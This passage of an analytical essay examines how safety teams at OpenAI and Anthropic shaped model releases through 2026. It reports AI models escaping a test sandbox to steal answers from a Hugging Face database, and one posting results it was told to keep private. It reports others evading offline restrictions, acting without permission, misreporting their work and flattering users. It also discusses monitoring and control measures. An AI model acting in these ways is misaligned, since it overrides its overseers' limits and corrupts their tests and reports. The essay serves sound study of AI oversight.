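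OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, which made the timing look bad. But Chen's memo came out before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so at least part of the reorganisation was not a reaction to the publicity. Constantin reports that the company described the split as streamlining before selling shares to the public, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

### Three careers

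Heidecke is the clearest example of promotion from within. He joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems three years later. As a manager he had to defend the company's pace. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and Heidecke said automation had allowed the company to strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

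Promotion may have made him see things the company's way. But he also knew far more than outsiders about what the automated tests could find, and a head of safety who had never changed his mind could have given the same answer. To tell whether his view had changed, one would have to know how much testing he thought a model needed in 2021.

Achiam's case is odder because he got a grander title when he lost his team. This looks a little like Selznick's formal co-optation, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI meant it that way, and he may have preferred thinking about the future to managing a team of seven. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left by mid-August 2026, as had Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been in the job for less than a year.

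Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and in 2025 also ran the Safety Advisory Group, left in July. A successor can take over her duties immediately, but may need years to build connections with engineers who will answer awkward questions. The risk managers at Saxon, one of the British banks, owed much of their influence to such connections.

Unlike Heidecke, Scandinaro came from a competitor directly to lead Preparedness, so he might have noticed habits that OpenAI's own staff had stopped seeing. He held the post for only about six months before moving to work on self-improving AI, which is too short a time to say whether an outsider does better in the job than someone promoted from within.

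### Two versions of GPT-4o and an open model

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the same week Sutskever and Leike resigned. That July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of Preparedness told the newspaper that a week had been enough time to complete the tests, but admitted that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

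According to the *GPT-4o system card*, the outside testers METR and Apollo Research carried out their assessments after the text version was already available.

The case is useful mainly as evidence of who controlled the release schedule. It does not show that GPT-4o was dangerous, and the tests did not find that it was. But if the results had been ambiguous and the testers had wanted another three weeks, someone would have had to cancel an event that the whole company was expecting. Under such conditions, tests can change a release only if the results are alarming, even though borderline results take longer to sort out.

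The second case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The model also endorsed people's doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May.

OpenAI wrote that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the one that had limited flattery. Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and did not identify flattery as the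 problem.

The company therefore had to decide whether to launch with good test results when a few testers were uneasy. It launched, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' view did not affect the launch, but it apparently had some influence on the company's rules for launches. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they were hard to measure and the other results looked good.

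A strong team identity does not seem to explain what happened. OpenAI's account does not suggest that executives dismissed the testers as outsiders or extremists, or even say that the testers belonged to a safety team. Their difficulty was that they had only a feeling to set against the other side's data. The episode came within weeks of Heidecke's remark about automation and shows the weakness of relying on automated tests, which can look only for problems that somebody has thought of.

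Safety concerns did delay a release that summer. On July 12, 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, which had been due the following week. He wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so OpenAI can't withdraw one after release, as it did with the flattering GPT-4o. The model came out on August 5.

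Safety staff probably influenced this decision, since they were the most likely to ask for more tests. But Altman didn't say who had asked. The model had also been delayed once before, which Altman attributed to a promising idea from the research team, and that may have made it easier to delay again.

### The break-in and two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using versions without the usual safeguards, including one of GPT-5.6 Sol and one of a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the test's answers, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts.

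A day before disclosing this, OpenAI said it had pulled back another internal model over safety concerns. That model had ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

The company first responded by stopping its most advanced models from running on research computers if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each project resume when it was safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) also says that the company's newest models intended for release had a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed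 on hold while staff did smaller ones and looked for evidence that the model would behave well.

OpenAI admitted that it had not previously monitored all training that involved tools, and had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. In the most serious cases, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

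The 30-minute rule gives safety staff something close to a right to stop a training run, although they share it with the researchers conducting the run. It also reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced before the Columbia disaster, when no one would act until they convinced managers that the foam was dangerous. OpenAI's staff are supposed to stop the run unless they can show that the alarm is false.

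The system had a real test on September 20, when a research model failed to find obscure information it was supposed to search for offline. The model looked for a way round its restrictions, reached a public chatbot over the internet and asked it for help 18 times. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* adds that the automatic cut-off did not work and staff had to stop the run by hand.

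That is much longer than 30 minutes. Perhaps the monitors didn't give the alert the highest priority, or staff hesitated to end an expensive run. September 20 was a Sunday, and a written right to stop something is of little use at the weekend if nobody uses it quickly.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November account.

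The September incident also exposed a fault in one of OpenAI's new safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. This one assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption was false, but the monitors did notice. The safety case was still better than none, because OpenAI could identify exactly which assumption had failed and repair it.

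### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint, its safety team had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and misreported what it had done. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, although it was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

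This is the best public example of an OpenAI safety team's influence. The team found specific faults in a model that had a planned release date, and OpenAI's decision matched those findings. After the flattery episode, OpenAI had promised to treat faults of this kind as reasons to block a release. In 2026 the safety team could describe what the model had done, unlike the testers in 2025, who could only say that something felt off.

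But OpenAI also had other reasons to delay the model. The company had just suspended its most advanced training. The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* notes that AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump the next day and that Altman was about to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference. That was a bad week to launch a model that exceeded its instructions. If the same test results had arrived in a quiet month with a competitor about to ship, OpenAI might have released the model with a warning.

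The product was also a modest upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, so holding it back was a smaller sacrifice than holding back a new generation would have been.

### Did the incident achieve what the teams had not?

In the two months after the break-in, OpenAI interrupted training twice, extended its monitoring and held back a model. Its safety teams had not visibly won changes on this scale in the previous three years. This might suggest that one embarrassing accident influenced the company more than four safety teams had.

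Ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said that their companies let them do what they thought necessary after scandals. OpenAI was concerned well before July 2026 that a model might escape its makers' control, and had founded its Superalignment team to deal with a very similar problem. By that July, executives could no longer treat the concern as hypothetical.

But OpenAI rebuilt its research environment within weeks partly because, as it says, it could build on monitoring and alignment research already under way. Without the previous years of research, the company could still have paused after an accident, but it would have had much less to do during the pause.

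The break-in was also only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* points out that most of the framework containing this threshold dates to 2023, when such dangers were theoretical. Preparedness did much of the early work on that framework. So a rule from the team's first months helped slow a model in August 2026, just after the team had, according to the Financial Times, ceased to exist. A count of the launches Preparedness stopped during its existence would leave out this later influence.

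Staff may also have had influence less formally. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If executives believed this, the researchers who stayed had some of the power that Hirschman ascribed to people who might leave. The earlier departures of safety leaders had made the threat of leaving believable, but this power would have come from technical staff as a whole.

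These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. After a similar accident, a company with no safety researchers would presumably also have stopped the training and apologised, but it might have resumed the same training a week later with a better firewall.

### Embedded assessors

OpenAI also brought in outsiders. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the break-in, initially for two days and eventually for six. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

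In September Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what they will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
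- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

An embedded assessor such as Apollo has two advantages over an employee. OpenAI can't promote or reorganise Apollo's staff, who also have no OpenAI shares to lose, and Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Under them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its report.

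The disadvantage is that assessors know less about what is happening at OpenAI. Apollo has six people working inside the company for four months. They may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches them, they have to bring OpenAI in first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

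These limits affect safety staff as well as the assessors. If a tester who thought a manager had buried a result tried to tell someone from Apollo quietly, OpenAI would learn of the conversation early on under the agreement. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

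OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Some restrictions are reasonable, since an assessor who can read everything could also leak it. But the access falls well short of what Altman promised, and thezvi is right to say so while welcoming the agreements. The assessors may find faults that OpenAI then fixes, but they have no vote on a release.

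### Safety inside research

OpenAI has a reasonable case for placing safety under the same vice president as research. The dangers now arise during training, so people who see only the finished model are involved too late. OpenAI says it applies its alignment methods at more stages of training and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout. Glaese can order these changes, while a safety team in a separate department would have to negotiate for each one.

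Working closely on model development should also keep safety teams better informed. Product teams sometimes hid launch dates from the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, but it would be difficult to hide a training run from people who work on it.

One objection is that Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and caution. When a delay would set back research, she has to weigh the two herself, probably in private. If safety had its own executive, the disagreement would reach Altman, who would have to choose openly between two people, as the head of NASA did in 2006. Combining the roles may lead to just as many delays, but probably to fewer recorded arguments about them.

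Critics also worry that no one assesses a model's risks together, a point Constantin makes about the division of Preparedness by subject. Skill at hacking and disobedience may each be tolerable in a model without the other, but the break-in came from the combination. A cybersecurity specialist who assumes that the model will obey, and an alignment specialist who assumes that the sandbox will hold, can each approve a model that neither would approve if they considered both risks.

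The problem is older than the 2026 reorganisation. In 2025 a former employee said that, even while working at OpenAI, they could never really tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them. A central Preparedness team existed at the time, so having such a team was not enough to make this clear to staff.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the three subject leaders all report to Jain, so one person now sees the whole. Jain may also be responsible for it, like the safety lead in the sepsis experiment. It is less clear whether Jain can step in, as that lead could, when each of the three leaders is satisfied but the combination still looks dangerous.

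In its November account, OpenAI says only that decisions about moving a model to the next stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. It doesn't say whether Jain, Glaese or someone else has to agree before the model moves on.

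## Anthropic: a company founded by people who left OpenAI

Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 for Anthropic, a competitor that other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and a group of colleagues had left after a bitter dispute with the company's executives, saying they wanted to put safety first. At Anthropic, they became executives themselves. If safety teams struggle mainly because their bosses don't share their worries, they should struggle least at Anthropic.

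### The departure from OpenAI

Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind the new company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He had worked on AI's risks since 2016 and came to think that how large they are depends on the choices of the people who build AI. A careful company could therefore make everyone's models safer. It would publish safety methods for others to copy, and its good practices would attract talented people, which would push competitors to adopt the same practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

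In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this but thinks candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they expect will please the company. Competitors would then get a false idea of what recruits care about.

Critics' accounts of the founding stress that Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that led to ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 specialised chips in a computer Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but other leaders backed Amodei. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, and researchers at Google and Meta began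 asking their bosses for the resources to build something similar.

Four future founders of Anthropic, including Amodei, had also co-written a paper on "scaling laws" that January. It showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size, which gave competitors a reason to build bigger ones.

The founders ran GPT-3, OpenAI's most important research project, so they were not an isolated safety team whose warnings nobody heard. Amodei's plan depended on holding the model back while people made it safer, but OpenAI was soon selling access to it. If those sales were part of the dispute, the founders' rank in research had let them decide how big GPT-3 would be but not when other people could use it.

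### When the whole company claims the identity

A team forms its identity by comparing itself with other groups. Safety researchers at OpenAI could compare themselves with the company's product engineers, but at Anthropic the obvious comparison is with OpenAI, so the engineers can think of themselves as safety people too. Davis writes in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* that the first of the five aims in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* of October 2026 is for the technical problems of AI safety to be solved.

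Self-selection seems to affect the whole company, not just its safety teams. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of its responsible practices. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well.

This should help a safety team, whose members aren't outsiders and can object to a launch by appealing to what nearly everyone at the company says they believe. But it can also make their objections easier to dismiss. Suppose competitors test their models for two weeks, Anthropic tests for four, and a tester thinks a new model needs eight. A product manager can sincerely reply that the company is already the careful one. A tester at a company that didn't claim to be careful wouldn't have to overcome that answer.

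There are also limits to how worried a typical member is supposed to be. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) urges people to avoid "doomerism", his term for thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way as well as for believing that disaster is inevitable. He says the least sensible voices on AI risk called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi objects that the label is a way to dismiss anyone much more concerned than Amodei. An employee who thinks Anthropic should stop training larger models altogether could be an outsider there for the same reason as at any other company.

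### The teams that remain separate

Anthropic still has specialist safety teams. Anthropic's *Alignment* page gives that team two jobs, training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and testing whether it really is. Amanda Askell, who left OpenAI in 2021 to join the founding group, leads the people who shape Claude's character, according to W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*

The combination lets people who find a fault also fix it, as the safety lead could in the sepsis experiment, but it means that the team is partly evaluating its own work. A researcher who spent six months training a model to be honest may not be the best person to notice that it has only learned to appear honest.

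The Frontier Red Team studies what the newest models can do, especially in cybersecurity and national security. The Insider's *НИИ Anthropic будет изучать влияние ИИ на экономику* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic merged the team with two other research groups into the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. Reporting to a founder probably raised the team's rank. But Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes its mission as producing evidence of emerging risks for decision-makers outside the company, in national security, policy and industry. A team can do that well and still have little to do with the release of any particular model.

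Some staff also criticise the company's own safety claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of part of the February 2026 Risk Report, mentions that METR saw a draft of an internal review of the same report. METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions of its own. In May, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public report along the lines its updated review anticipated. This is evidence that criticism can change what Anthropic writes about a model's risks, but not that it changed a release, because the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, was already in use.

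The clearest case of a narrower release is Claude Mythos, in April 2026. The model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. According to thezvi's *AI #163*, Anthropic gave it to cybersecurity companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of putting it on general sale, so that they could repair the software first. Anthropic had to test the model to learn of this ability, so the testers almost certainly influenced the decision.

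How much Anthropic's safety teams influenced the delay of Mythos depends on what the executives would otherwise have done. A general launch might have let criminals break into hospitals and banks, and any company with competent lawyers would have hesitated. In October Amodei listed the delay among the costly choices Anthropic had made for its mission, along with strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

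Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's own list included Anthropic's enormous spending on computing power and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked real targets. The letter blamed a misconfiguration rather than the model's goals, and Anthropic later walked it back.

### The promise to pause

Calvin's list also included the February 2026 change to Anthropic's safety policy, when version 3.0 dropped a promise to pause training. The original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to pause temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

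The company gave two main reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. It had hoped the AI industry would come to agree about the risks, but this hadn't happened. It also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

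Anthropic has replaced the promise with two lists, one of measures it will take alone and one of measures it thinks every company should have to take. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replies that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because the company can rewrite it at any time. He also sees a problem with having two lists, because if the second describes what it would take to keep the world safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

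I think the critics are right on at least one point, that competition was not a surprise. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set a company back, and pausing does so most when competitors are close behind. Anthropic could have foreseen that in 2023. In its defence, a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so before the promise comes due.

Under the old rule, safety staff who could show that safeguards were inadequate didn't have to persuade executives to pause, because executives would have had to break the policy openly to continue. Under the new policy, staff have to convince them that the benefits of a pause outweigh its drawbacks. Some employees had presumably joined because of the old promise, since it was one of the best-known practices that set Anthropic apart. Recruits who followed Amodei's advice may have told OpenAI that this was why they chose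 Anthropic.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, also resigned that February, Global News reports. He left about two weeks before the company announced the new policy.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had worked on pretraining, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, so he helped make the models more capable and was not on a safety team. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). His warning is harder to dismiss as marketing because he no longer gained anything from a higher valuation.

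The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports his complaint that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the competitive pressure around it. He did not say the work was fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

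Two people who still worked at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

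Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements about safety from leading AI companies since 2023, and says one real difference this time is that serving team leaders agreed. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon chose exit, while Hubinger and Marks stayed and used voice. Their statements suggest that Anthropic's safety leads feel freer to speak than many of the AI workers who said in surveys that they stay quiet. But public warnings from a safety lead don't necessarily delay a release, and they may even benefit a company that values its reputation for candour.

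Marks, writing in a personal capacity about AI developers in general, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In the post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon made the related claim that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private.

If Marks is right, promotion doesn't reliably make people complacent, which is one of the main worries about moving safety staff into management. But the same pattern could arise in other ways. Senior people at Anthropic are often early employees, and those who joined a tiny company with a safety mission were probably more worried than those who later joined a famous one with excellent pay. For example, if 80% of a company's 100 early employees and 40% of its 900 later ones are gravely worried, then 44% of all staff are. If half the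 managers come from each group and promotion doesn't change anyone's mind, 60% of managers are worried.

Senior staff may also know more, because they see unreleased models and the results of unpublished tests. Or Marks, who was giving his impression rather than survey results, may talk mostly to senior people who work on safety. Finding out whether people stay concerned after they are promoted would require asking the same people before and after promotion.

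### The argument about less careful rivals

Anthropic's leaders may be at least as worried as its safety staff, but the company still builds more powerful models. Miles Brundage had said something similar about OpenAI's leaders. The disagreement is less about how dangerous AI is than about how to respond to the danger.

Marks says companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The second makes concern about AI a reason to move fast. If powerful AI is coming anyway, and other companies would build it less carefully, a careful company that drops out makes the world more dangerous. Coxon describes Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" for this reason.

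Amodei rejects that description. He writes that his strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible so that others copy them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that this works better for a leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field, but he says in a footnote that it also works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Calvin's list, however, includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei's footnote is right, that comment is too strong, and Anthropic could fall slightly behind without giving up the strategy.

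Critics dispute the assumption that powerful AI was coming anyway. They say that Google's executives didn't invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT appeared, and that no Chinese company could have raised the money for something so expensive and unproven. On this view, the founders helped start the race that they now give as a reason for continuing to build AI. That may exaggerate their importance, since others at OpenAI also wanted to build bigger models. Somebody else would probably have had the idea within a few years, though even that delay would have been valuable.

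Even if the race is inevitable, Anthropic could make it safer or more dangerous on balance. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without Anthropic is 20%, and its safety methods, once others copy them, cut this by a quarter to 15%. If its presence also speeds everyone up enough to raise the risk by a third, the risk returns to 20%. Nobody has measured either effect. thezvi adds that pulling competitors up to Anthropic's standard does little good if that standard is woefully inadequate.

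Another difficulty is that every company can use the argument. Social identity theory predicts that people will overrate their own group on the quality it values most, which at Anthropic is carefulness. Staff who are sure their competitors are less responsible may be right, but they would probably feel just as sure if they were wrong.

The argument, like the reason Hirschman's Vietnam-era officials gave for staying, seems stronger the worse things get, so it has no obvious stopping point. But Amodei, who believes AI can be built safely, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi asks why Amodei expects to notice if it can't. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause by every relevant company and country would be desirable, since the fear of less careful rivals is no objection to that.

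This argument is harder for a safety team to answer than indifference. A frightening test result might change the mind of an executive who doesn't care about catastrophe, but one who believes in the race may see it as proof that Anthropic has to stay ahead.

Amodei called for a slower pace in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors, and that the pretraining delay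 could continue past January.

A 14-day wait looks rather short given how much Claude's role in the company's model research and development has grown. Claude was leading 26% of that work by August, up from none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

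Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens from teams that train and run its models. These people did not apply for safety jobs, so the move is an unusual test of how much a safety team's identity depends on who joins it. If 200 safety staff average 0.83 on the earlier scale of distance from the company, and 100 colleagues join at 0, the average immediately drops to 0.55. The newcomers would still have friends in their old departments, who could help when the safety team needs someone to delay a training run. They might also bring those departments' ideas about how much testing is enough.

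### The interpretability team changes its priorities

A specialist team can also move closer to its company by changing what it works on. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model, instead of judging it only by what it writes. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

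One practical reason he gives is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. He also says the company needs people to investigate why its models misbehaved in recent incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, and such investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

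A sceptic could call this co-optation, since a team with a long-term scientific aim has ended up serving its employer's immediate needs. Amodei has also described a commercial need, writing that banks can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.

A simpler explanation is that the research itself proved disappointing. In 2023 researchers found that particular combinations of artificial neurons seemed to stand for particular concepts, which raised hopes of a complete map. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how those hopes faded. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a combination that supposedly meant "God" could respond to text unrelated to religion. When used for tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

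Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, a year before Lindsey's announcement. It is more likely that the two teams had run into the same scientific difficulty than that both had given in to commercial pressure, though their companies compete.

The change probably gives Anthropic's team more influence over releases. A monitor that catches a model hiding something can delay that model's release, while a complete theory of neural networks that is ten years away would come too late to do so. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors. The change may cause problems later if the practical methods stop working on much more capable models and nobody has kept up the slower research that might have replaced them.

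### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic has also tried to bring in observers who do not become part of the company. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

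Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. These terms are much more generous than OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research.

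METR's staff see Anthropic's daily work up close but aren't employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine, so a rising valuation gives METR's staff no reason to keep quiet about problems. But after a year of sharing an office with Anthropic's researchers, they may start to take the company's assumptions for granted. METR could reduce this risk by rotating them.

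The comparison with banks is also too flattering because a bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose someone else. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish.

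The first big test of the redaction rules came within a month, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

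This is the argument about less careful rivals again, now used to justify secrecy. It has some merit, since competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research. Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risk of misaligned AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. That subject was less commercially sensitive, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive.

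Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret it. Other experts would be most useful for evidence this ambiguous, but they can't see it. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

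## Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI: safety teams in larger companies

A tester at Anthropic who wants to delay a launch can appeal to the company's founding mission of AI safety. This is harder at Google, Meta and Microsoft, which made their money from advertising or software long before they released chatbots. Elon Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI when he founded it in 2023, but it now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

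Large companies also have more places to put a safety team. Google has placed safety staff in its research division, its main AI laboratory and the department that deals with governments. Moving a team within the company can matter as much as closing it, because the move changes whom the team talks to every day and who decides its members' promotions.

### Google's Ethical AI team

The best-known conflict at Google began with a research paper. Margaret Mitchell had started the Ethical AI team in the company's Google Brain research division, and for about two years she led it with Timnit Gebru, a prominent computer scientist. In 2020 they and others wrote a paper that raised ethical concerns about some of the AI systems Google had helped develop. Gebru and her managers disagreed about publishing it, and by the end of the year she was no longer at Google. According to Fortune (2021), Gebru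 said Google fired her after she questioned how it treated Black employees, while Google insisted that she had resigned.

Mitchell criticised the company publicly. *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (Axios, 2021) cites a source who said she had also searched company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination. Google locked her out of her email in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. According to NDTV, Google said she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. A research director and a company lawyer told her team about the dismissal in a meeting called at short notice, and gave little explanation.

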